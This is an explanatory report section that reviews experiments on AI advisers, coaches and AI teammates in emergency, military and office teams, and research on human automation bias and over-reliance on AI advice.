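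Every participant did an easy and a hard version of the task, each with and without AI, and the researchers varied the order to balance out the effects of practice. The easy version had five threats, one after another, while the hard one had fourteen, some at the same time. One language model made an overall plan, a second turned it into suggested next steps within about ten seconds, and a third answered questions. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

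| | 5 threats, no AI | 5 threats, AI | 14 threats, no AI | 14 threats, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Average time before investigation | 41 seconds | 48 seconds | 73 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the simulation | 6.0 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes |

The researchers found the advice mostly credible, but it did not help people resolve more threats or respond faster. In the hard version, participants with AI investigated significantly fewer of the fourteen threats, a drop of just over two. The number they resolved hardly changed, so the main effect was that they learned less about what was happening. On a real site, an uninvestigated threat might be a lost civilian or an attacker.

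This may be because participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, according to the eye-tracking data, which left less time to watch the site. The share was about the same in the easy and hard versions. They could apparently spare this time with five threats, but not with fourteen. They also trusted the assistant less in the hard version, and asked it only about one substantial question per run. Some of its answers were wrong. When one participant asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although there was only one.

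Price and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and novices had to learn the task and the assistant at the same time. The task may have been too simple to need advice, since most threats called for sending a suitable unit and leaving it there. The assistant showed dense text in a separate window and had no data on where the units were, so it could not recommend the nearest one. The models it used, o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o, are out of date.

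A newer model would probably make fewer errors and write more briefly, and a better interface could put its advice on the map. Either might reverse the result. But much of the problem was having something else to read during an emergency, and more accurate advice would not fix that. The staff-college groups had one officer operate the AI while the others attended to the battle, which someone working alone could not do.

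## AI that coaches a team or works as a member of it

The assistant in the CAE experiment advised people about threats, and reading its advice left them less time to watch the site. A coaching system instead monitors how the members of a team work together, and sends a message only when it estimates that the benefit will outweigh the harm of interrupting. Other software fills a role on the team, such as pilot. Researchers have tested both kinds mostly in simulators and games. In those tests, coaching seems to have helped weak teams more than strong ones, and a skilled AI member sometimes made its human teammates coordinate worse.

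### How a coach decides whether to interrupt

Suppose a medic, an engineer and a third rescuer are searching a collapsed building. The medic has asked the engineer for help twice and had no response. A coaching system would go through four steps:

1. Record what people say and do, including the requests, everyone's position and what each person can see.
2. Estimate what each member knows, intends and needs. The engineer may have missed the requests, or may have heard them and be on the way.
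3. Compare the likely benefit of a message with the cost of distracting someone.
4. Choose a recipient and a wording, and send the message.

The estimate and the decision both come down to arithmetic. In an invented example, the coach starts with a 30% probability that coordination has broken down. Two unanswered requests occur 60% of the time in teams with that problem and 20% of the time in teams without it. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

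(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.56

Suppose a reminder gains 10 points for a team with the problem and nothing for other teams, but always loses 4 points by distracting the team. Its expected value was 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 before the requests and is now 0.56 × 10 − 4 = 1.6, so the coach sends it.

*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI coach that works roughly as follows. It keeps running estimates of five aspects of teamwork, including coordination and motivation, and predicts how each of seven possible messages would change them. Other programs supply its data, such as who has left requests unanswered and how anxious each player is. The coach has no model of the building or the rescue. The hard part is finding realistic numbers for the links between the variables, which the designers set by hand using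 "background knowledge and significant guesswork".

### Six coaches in a simulated rescue

This coach was one of six in ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a four-year programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams*, human collaboration depends on shared mental models and on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people know and intend. The programme aimed to give machines a basic version of these skills.

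*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third experiment, in which 113 teams of three played two 17-minute rescue missions in the video game Minecraft. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of the AI coaches. The players, mostly young men, used their own computers and talked over a voice link.

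Each player held information that the others needed. Only the medic could identify a victim's injuries, which determined the right evacuation point. The engineer could clear rubble and knew which rooms were likely to collapse. The transporter moved fastest and could detect victims from outside a room. Stabilising a critically injured victim required two people to stand close by. Players could place markers that appeared on a shared map. Unexpectedly for the players, new rubble blocked part of the building in the first mission and the shared map stopped working in the second.

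The coaches received the players' actions, markers, fields of view and answers to earlier questionnaires, but did not know where undiscovered victims were. They could not do any rescue work and could only send text messages to one, two or all three players.

### Did the advised teams score higher?

Overall, the advised teams did not clearly outscore the unadvised teams. Bendell and colleagues found no significant effect of adviser type on the score in the second mission (p = 0.38). The test covered only the 53 teams that earlier measures had marked as either weak or strong in both game skills and teamwork.

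The effect depended on whether the team was weak or strong (p = 0.019). Weak teams scored higher with an AI coach than without an adviser, and gained about as much as they did from a human adviser. Strong teams may have scored lower with an AI coach. This is plausible because a team that already shares information well has less to gain from reminders and still has to read them. But if weak and strong teams were spread evenly across the conditions, the comparison included only about seven unadvised teams, three or four of each kind. The analysis also pooled six coaches that behaved very differently.

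The best sign of improved coordination was the time players lost while trapped in collapsing rooms. Teams without advice lost the most time this way (p = 0.005). The engineer knew which rooms were dangerous, so when a colleague got trapped, it often meant that a warning had not reached them.

Pynadath and colleagues report that teams with a human adviser did not significantly outscore unadvised teams either, so the lack of a clear gain with the AI adviser does not show that a person would have coached better. The short game may have left an adviser little room to improve scores, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit.

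Teams with Pynadath and colleagues' own coach had the lowest mission scores, but they also started with weaker game skills and received the fewest messages. They had the highest rating for collective effort, above even teams with a human adviser, so an evaluation that measured only effort would have ranked this coach first.

### Which messages helped

In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the coaches' messages by content and compared the mix each team received with that team's score in the second mission.

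| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | A victim near you is ready to move | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Motivation | Great job | 30.2% | −0.24 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that the useful messages gave objective information to the right person at the right time, while encouragement alone did harm. One coach sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in about 15 minutes, and in the same mission praised players 11 times for adapting their behaviour. The players received one of these messages about every 18 seconds while they were trying to hear each other.

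The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The analysis also classified messages by their content, not by whether they were well timed. Teams that received the most encouragement also received the most messages overall, so the number of interruptions alone may have caused the harm.

Coaches also react to the teams they watch, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) analysed each coach separately. With one coach, teams that received a larger share of reminders about markers placed fewer markers. The reminders may have annoyed people, but the coach may also have sent more of them to teams that were neglecting their markers. The Copenhagen dispatch trial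 avoided this problem by suppressing alerts at random, and a test of coaching messages could do the same.

Comparing a team's behaviour before and after a message doesn't solve the problem either. When Pynadath and colleagues' coach pointed out that a player was ignoring a colleague's requests, ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. If improvement were as likely as not in each mission, a result at least that good would occur about 12% of the time. Also, the coach sent this message when things were going badly, so some improvement was likely anyway. After a more general suggestion that someone help a player with several unanswered requests, behaviour improved in only 2 of 20 missions.

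The form of advice may matter as well as its content. Amresh, Cooke and Fouse found that people followed explicit instructions less than guidance that shaped the information they had, and responded more to unrequested advice than to advice they had to request. For a rescue team, this favours a message such as "the room ahead is unstable" over "go left". It also means that a wrong message could spread without anyone asking for it.

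Adam Fouse, who worked on ASIST at the research company Aptima, told ASU News that the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "was a bit limited" (*Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*). A later ASIST experiment switched to a bomb-disposal task and let players answer the coach by picking from a list of replies. According to *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), a team's performance strongly influenced how its members rated their own teamwork but did not significantly affect how they rated the coach. Players' opinions of a coach are therefore a poor guide to whether it helps.

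### A coach that pays for its interruptions

*Socratic* (2025) reports a clearer gain. It compared coached and uncoached teams on two simulated tasks. Coached teams averaged 90.8, against 78.6 for uncoached teams (p < 0.001), even after a penalty was subtracted for the time they spent reading and responding to messages. The coach intervened about four times per run in one task and twice in the other.

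Scores varied much less among coached teams (a standard deviation of 8.4 against 21.7). This is consistent with the coach mainly preventing very bad runs, and it resembles the ASIST finding that weak teams gained most. The coach helped even though its model of the team was imperfect. When the researchers gave the model a goal, such as rescuing the victims at City Hall, it achieved that goal 79% of the time in one task and 58% in the other.

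Penalizing interruptions makes this a fairer test than a raw score would be. But the designers of a small simulation can list most of the plans a team might follow, whereas a fire crew may switch to one that nobody listed. A coach could then mistake a sensible adaptation for an error. Neither *Socratic*'s score nor the ASIST scores show whether players questioned their assessment of the situation, so the evidence for coaching concerns coordination much more than team critical thinking.

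### Software in the pilot's seat

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Christopher Myers and colleagues gave software a full role in a simulated three-member drone crew that photographs targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point, the pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer needs a suitable speed and altitude for each picture. They communicate by typed messages, and none of them can do the job without the other two.

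The researchers compared three kinds of pilot, with ten crews for each. One was a program built on ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. Another was a novice human, and the third was a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Crews with the experimenter did best. Crews with the software pilot matched those with the novice on overall mission performance but dealt with individual targets less efficiently.

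The crews' messages may explain this result. The researchers distinguished between pushing information (sending it before anyone asks), which is a form of implicit coordination, and pulling it (requesting it). Crews that pushed more information had better situation awareness, but crews with the software pilot pushed and pulled less than all-human crews. The pilot rarely anticipated what the others would need, and over time its human teammates became more passive too. In the background to their emergency-response experiment, McNeese and colleagues also cite findings that artificial team members disrupt the normal flow of information and make coordination rigid.

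Rigid coordination means that a crew keeps repeating the same sequence of exchanges, whatever is happening. The navigator sends the route, the pilot acknowledges it and the photographer reports a picture, even when a new target calls for a different order. In overly loose coordination, the sequence changes so much that members can't predict who will tell them what. To measure this, the researchers recorded who was sending messages at each moment and used a technique called joint recurrence quantification analysis to look for repeated patterns. One result is called determinism:

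Determinism = repeats that belong to longer repeated sequences ÷ all repeats

If a crew's record contained 200 repeats and 180 of them belonged to longer sequences, determinism would be 0.9, which would suggest a fixed routine. If only 40 did, determinism would be 0.2 and the exchanges would be hard to predict. Like the anticipation ratio, determinism does not take into account the content of the messages.

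Crews with the software pilot were the most rigid, the novice crews were the least rigid, and the experimenter's crews fell in between. The experimenter was a skilled pilot who knew when to share information, and that skill could have produced both those crews' intermediate pattern and their better performance. The result therefore doesn't establish that moderate stability makes a crew effective, though that would fit Cooke's view that a team thinks through its interactions.

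A later experiment in the series tested recovery from failures. Crews faced faulty equipment, a pilot that behaved wrongly, and a cyberattack. Those whose coordination was neither rigid nor loose coped better with all three. In this experiment a hidden person played the software pilot, so it tested how people respond to a failing artificial colleague and not whether software can help a crew recover. (A later section considers training people with AI that fails on purpose.)

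### Mixed teams in a simulated emergency

McNeese and colleagues varied the number of people and AI agents in NeoCITIES, a simulation in which three players send police, fire and hazardous-materials units to incidents around a city. Some incidents need units from several players in a set order. A tanker collision, for instance, needs a squad car, a fire engine and a chemical truck. Sixty people recruited online each played five rounds of about five minutes. The study had ten teams for each mix of people and AI agents, including ten with no people.

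| Team | Score | Members' rating of team cognition (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | Lowest | 74.8 |
| Two people, one AI | Middle | 43.8 |
| One person, two AIs | Middle | 43.0 |
| Three AIs | Highest | – |

Adding one AI raised the score above that of an all-human team, while adding a second made no significant further difference. The mixed teams did worse than the AI alone, so they did not achieve complementarity. Their members also felt that they shared much less understanding. (The paper's abstract puts that drop at 58%, but the ratings fell by about 42%.)

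The comparison favours the software because the agents had trained on the same simulation for 200,000 rounds, while the people had read a page of instructions and watched short videos. The score also rewarded sending the correct units quickly, which the agents had been trained to do.

Teams with AI also had higher "team situation awareness", but the researchers calculated it from whether units arrived in the correct order and close together. An agent that sends the right vehicle promptly raises this figure even if its human colleagues understand no more than before. The agents could not send or read messages, so nobody could ask them for help, warn them or question a choice. The experiment is good evidence that fast software can speed up a well-defined dispatching job, but it provides little evidence about a real control room, where someone has to notice if a caller's account is wrong.

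### When a better player makes the team worse

Adding a faster member doesn't always help a team, because people who share a space also have to predict each other's movements. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, replaced one player in some two-person teams with the AI built into a Nintendo game. The AI played better than most people, but team performance fell and coordination failures increased, especially at first and in teams of low or medium skill.

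Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes an experiment in which 110 two-person teams played twelve rounds of gathering ingredients in a virtual kitchen. Two teams shared each kitchen, so the four characters had to avoid colliding. After six rounds, an AI replaced one player in some teams. When playing alone, the AI averaged 7.5 ingredients per round and people averaged 6.4.

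In the next round, those teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap then halved, and disappeared by the last round. The human teams in the same kitchens also did worse at first, and their losses made up half of the total drop. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people working with the AI became worse at anticipating others' movements and bumped into them more often. Highly skilled teams did not do worse, perhaps because their routines could accommodate the change more easily.

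Part of the drop may have come from losing a familiar partner, which would also happen with a new human player. Kogut responds to this objection by pointing to the effect on the neighbouring team. That is some evidence against it, but a clumsy human newcomer could also get in the neighbours' way. Most people (84%) also preferred human teammates, although the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. An experiment at the University of Newcastle used an AI player matched in skill to the human players in a game like Pong. All-human teams still did better, and Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) attributes this to people's better intuition about what a partner will do.

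The neighbouring team's losses are the most useful finding for emergency services. A fire service testing a search robot would naturally measure only the crew working with it. If people can't anticipate the robot's movements, the crew on the next staircase may slow down too, and the test would miss it. The recovery within six rounds is encouraging, but each round lasted one minute and repeated the same task, whereas a crew may meet a particular kind of emergency only once a year.

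### Three months with a robot assistant

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) followed 62 US military cadets through a three-month course of command-and-control exercises. Forty-one worked with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Both kinds of assistant gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats.

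The study mainly measured individual moral judgement rather than teamwork. At the end, each cadet answered a moral dilemma alone, choosing among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sparing soldiers at civilians' expense meant fewer deaths overall, about four million instead of six million. The cadets answered once unaided, again after their assistant advised minimising total deaths, and a third time after it advised protecting civilians.

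After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%) changed their answers. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original answers. Cadets advised by the robot often wrote that they distrusted a computer's moral judgment, but its advice changed the answers of about the same share of cadets as the human's did.

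The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so it is unclear how many cadets would have changed their minds simply because someone asked again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the changes can't count as over-reliance. Three months also may not have created a close working relationship. One cadet with a human assistant wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the assistant's official title. The results don't show whether the cadets coordinated better with a robot or a person during the exercises.

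### Conversational AI in office teams

Several of these findings depend on agents that could hardly converse. The software pilot handled only limited text, the NeoCITIES agents were silent, and the Super Mario player was part of the game. The ASIST coaches sent messages but didn't hold conversations. A current language model could explain a plan, answer a challenge or ask what a colleague needs, so the older results on rigid coordination may not describe newer systems. Interruptions are likely to remain a problem for longer, because software can write fluently without being able to detect when a paramedic is too busy to read.

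Recent team experiments with language models come mainly from office work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing solutions to real product problems. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. The researchers randomly gave some individuals and some pairs access to generative AI. Independent evaluators judged the solutions.

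People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, whereas those with it made more balanced proposals whatever their background. The gains came mainly from better initial ideas. AI did not make people much better at choosing among ideas, where human judgement remained useful.

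A planning staff with a few quiet days is the high-stakes team in this report most like these professionals, because it also has to develop options from different kinds of expertise. But product developers can discard a bad idea with little harm, and their market does not change while they talk. Balanced proposals could also reduce consultation within a staff without anyone noticing. A logistics officer whose AI-assisted draft already covers air operations has less reason to consult the air operations officer, who may know something that is not in any document.

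The result transfers even less well to an ambulance crew. One paramedic with a good chatbot might write a treatment plan as well as two could, but still couldn't drive and treat the patient at the same time. The second paramedic also notices things that the first missed and so never typed into the chatbot.

Productivity figures can hide this loss of people. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 participants to human-human or human-AI teams that made advertisements for a think tank. The human-AI teams produced 50% more ads per worker, and their text was better. But "per worker" counts only the people, so if two people make 20 ads together, one person with an AI would make 15. An advertising agency could use the saved salary to hire someone else, but a rescue team that replaces a member with an AI has one fewer person on the scene.

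## How a person comes to over-rely on AI advice

Most AI decision support reaches a team through one person, such as a dispatcher reading an alert or an officer reading a plan. If that person accepts a wrong answer, the rest of the team works from it. Researchers have studied how people decide whether to accept AI advice mostly with people working alone. They find that people often follow advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them, but also ignore a good deal of correct advice.

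### Automation bias in a single decision

An analyst is watching video from a drone when the software draws a box around a vehicle under some trees and labels it a rocket launcher. Without the label, she would have studied the vehicle's shape, followed its tracks back along the road and checked whether any friendly unit was nearby. Automation bias can change what she does at several points:

1. She searches less. The label answers the question she was about to investigate, so she doesn't follow the tracks.
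2. She reads the evidence to fit the label. A long shape on the roof could be a ladder or a launch tube, and she now sees a tube.
3. She grows more confident. The label and the tube look like two separate reasons for the same conclusion, although she saw a tube only because of the label.

Suppose the software's labels are right nine times out of ten, so the odds are 9 to 1 that this is a launcher. Shapes like the one on the roof are equally common on launchers and ordinary trucks, so seeing one should not change the odds. If the analyst treats the shape as three times more likely on a launcher, her odds become 27 to 1. She then puts the chance of a mistake below 4%, although it is still 10%.

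An analyst could study the video carefully and still make this mistake, so over-reliance can happen without laziness. The experiments below give conflicting results on how much laziness is involved.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what no alert reported

An analyst who reports a truck as a launcher because the software labeled it one has made an error of commission by acting on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a night-shift nurse whose dashboard rates a patient as low risk. She moves on to other patients and misses a heart rate that has been rising slowly for hours.

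Omissions are harder to study because nothing visible happens. For example, the main analysis of the Copenhagen dispatch trial covered only calls in which the software had suspected a cardiac arrest, and the software missed 15% of arrests. A dispatcher who had come to wait for alerts might have reacted more slowly to those missed arrests than she used to, and that analysis could not have revealed it.

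People also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same, according to psychological research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). An emergency service that investigates only harmful actions may never find out what its staff failed to notice.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Checking takes time, and the better the software is, the less often a check finds an error. If a check takes two minutes and one recommendation in ten is wrong, a person finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If one in a thousand is wrong, each error takes more than 33 hours to find. Most people would stop checking long before that, and on an ordinary day this would do no harm.

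Experimental evidence fits this reasoning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

More accurate software can be safer even if the crew stops checking its recommendations. If software is wrong 10% of the time and the crew catches 80% of its errors, 2% of its recommendations still go through wrong. With software that is wrong 1% of the time, only 1% go through wrong even if the crew catches no errors. But errors may not arrive at a steady rate. After the crew has lost the habit of checking, an unfamiliar type of building, or an enemy who has learned to deceive the software, can produce many errors at once.

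Organisations can build over-reliance on automation into their procedures. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An operator who follows such a practice is obeying her organisation, so testing her for personal bias would not reveal the cause.

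A heavy workload makes checking even harder. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites systematic reviews that identify task complexity, mental load and the effort of verification as the main influences on over-reliance in health care. A dispatcher with five more calls waiting, for example, has a reason to accept the software's answer instead of asking the caller another question about the patient's breathing.

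### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested AI advice on a military task with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants worked alone. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features, practised on five images with feedback, and then saw ten more. They had ten seconds for each easier image and seven for each harder one, in which something completely hid part of the aircraft.

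After a person first answered a question, the survey usually showed a recommendation and let them change their answer. It attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. A random recommendation with two possible answers disagrees with a person only about half the time, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. The rate with AI advice depended on what people knew about AI and how well they had done in practice:

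| Group | Changed their answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Least background in AI | 20% |
| Moderate background in AI | 25% |
| Most background in AI | 16% |
| No practice answers right | Over 25% |
| All practice answers right | 18% |

"Background" combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot judge it about right.

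The rates in the table do not establish this, because they count correcting a mistake the same as abandoning a right answer. Another of their results is more relevant. Among people who had done badly during practice, the success rate in using AI advice rose with background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Hard images also made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer, but deferring to the AI more often is reasonable when they can't see the whole aircraft.

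### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured over-reliance using only the easier images, on which a person could check the AI's advice by looking.

| | Cadets | Public |
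|---|---|---|
| Practice answers right | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier trials with AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of trials where it was wrong (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not explain why they differ, although in both the cadets' rate is a little over half the public's. The last row is the most useful, but it still includes people whose first answer was wrong, and over-reliance as defined earlier requires a right first answer. If practice scores roughly indicate how often people's first answers were right, the cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers after wrong advice, and the public about 35%.

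Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust more closely matched the system's reliability. They suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. The public's practice score was close to what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing loses little by deferring to the AI. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice images measure skill only crudely. Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference in the same analysis, which counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets. In addition, the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

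Another piece of evidence for calibration is weaker than it looks. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and Kahn and colleagues see this as a sensible response to a sign of quality. However, the advice was right about half the time under either description. The cadets were responding to what they were told about the system, and exaggerated claims might have had the same effect.

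The cadets' survey gives some reason to doubt that military training makes people defer to machines, a possibility that Kahn and colleagues had set out to test. It is much weaker evidence about how an officer would behave under fire. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer at a screen may see the software's label first. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so the cadets did not have months of good experience with the system to make them complacent, and no commander was waiting for their answers. An officer might check less because of fear and fatigue, or more because she could kill the wrong people. The survey also could not detect errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the work with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

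### Misleading predictions in intensive care

AI advice can also lead people to go badly wrong on cases they would have handled well alone. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University showed this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw an AI's percentage estimate of the risk of an emergency, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or both.

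The researchers scored how well the ratings separated patients heading for an emergency from those who were not. They report in AI Frontiers that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% means that participants are, on average, more worried about the patients who are safe than about the emergencies. Suppose that without AI, they give an average rating of 7 to the emergencies and 4 to the others, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss closes it, so that the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups, and a 120% loss reverses it to −0.6 points.

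An average over all cases could easily hide this. If the AI were highly accurate on 90% of cases and badly misleading on the rest, a 60% gain on the accurate cases and a 108% loss on the others would average to a gain of about 43%. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the system, and in one case out of ten its nurses would be unable to tell who was in danger.

Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. People in the experiment still followed the AI's answer when the highlighted data on the screen failed to support it. Rayo told Ohio State News that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A different design might give explanations more influence.

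The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers say participants were not slacking or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Their account fits the second step in the analyst's decision, in which a person looks at the evidence and interprets it to match the advice.

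The experiment is also evidence against the hopeful idea, from research on complementarity, that people who know a subject will know when to distrust advice about it. Some of the misleading predictions concerned routine cases that participants handled easily without AI. However, most participants were undergraduates, and there were too few licensed nurses to conclude much about experienced staff. Participants also couldn't go to the bedside or ask a colleague, and the largest losses in performance came from the AI's worst predictions, which a good system might rarely make.

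### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a limited task, as people do with a calculator. Their three experiments and a small replication involved 1,372 people, who worked alone on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

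In the first experiment, 121 people had no AI and 238 could consult a chatbot if they wanted. On some puzzles, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to confidently give the tempting wrong answer.

| | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) suggests that AI suppresses the sense that something doesn't add up. The experiments are consistent with that, but they measured answers and confidence, not the feeling.

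The 80% figure overstates the problem. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. When the chatbot was wrong, people got 68.5% wrong, about 14 percentage points more. Many people who "surrendered" would therefore have made the same mistake alone. Others may have checked the chatbot's answer but reasoned badly and found it convincing.

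The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but did not follow wrong advice more often than people with unlimited time (72% against 75%). The time limit did make it harder to recover from wrong advice. Across all the experiments, when the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it still found the right answer in about 18% of cases without special pressure, but in only 6% with the time limit. This suggests that an ambulance crew that suspects the software is wrong also needs time to work out what is wrong with the patient.

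In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group, but they still followed most of it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the feedback.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

Officers and emergency managers seldom learn immediately whether advice was right. They see a result later, after making several decisions and often after receiving advice from several systems. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what people learn from such results. Their analysis covers 26 video-game players who each commanded a simulated naval force alone.

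A player had five aircraft to divide between attacking an enemy carrier and defending their own. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on defence and another how many to send on attack. The player decided once a minute for up to seven minutes and saw a score at the end. Each player played six games that counted.

Scores depended most on the timing of the defence. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several immediately. Attack timing mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser recommended, to attacking late. They overrode the attack adviser while still following the defence adviser, whose advice had hurt their scores more. After heavy losses, players also tended to become more defensive overall.

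The same could happen on a staff that receives an enemy estimate from one program and a supply plan from another. If the operation fails, the officers may stop trusting the supply program because they saw the shortages, even though the enemy estimate caused them. They would then under-rely on the supply program while still over-relying on the one that produced the estimate.

This is early evidence. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did next, but a player who attacked later after a loss may have been trying something new rather than blaming anyone. The researchers did not analyse the questionnaires that asked players what they thought of each adviser. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, without proving that it was best.

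### Rejecting good advice

Relying too little on a system can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, where they say the crew rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The air-defence officer also had the correct altitude on his console, but he may have distrusted the system or not taken in what it displayed.

The size of the problem is hard to establish. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are too high to count only rejections. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. But the cadets' first answers were usually right, so most correct recommendations agreed with them and left nothing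 to reject. The count appears to include people who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a better idea of how often people make mistakes when they don't use available advice. When the chatbot was set to give the right answer, people still got 29% of the puzzles wrong. At most about 4 of those 29 percentage points came from people who asked the chatbot and rejected its answer. The rest came from people who never asked. They missed the chatbot's correct answer, though this isn't under-reliance in the strict sense because they had no advice to reject.

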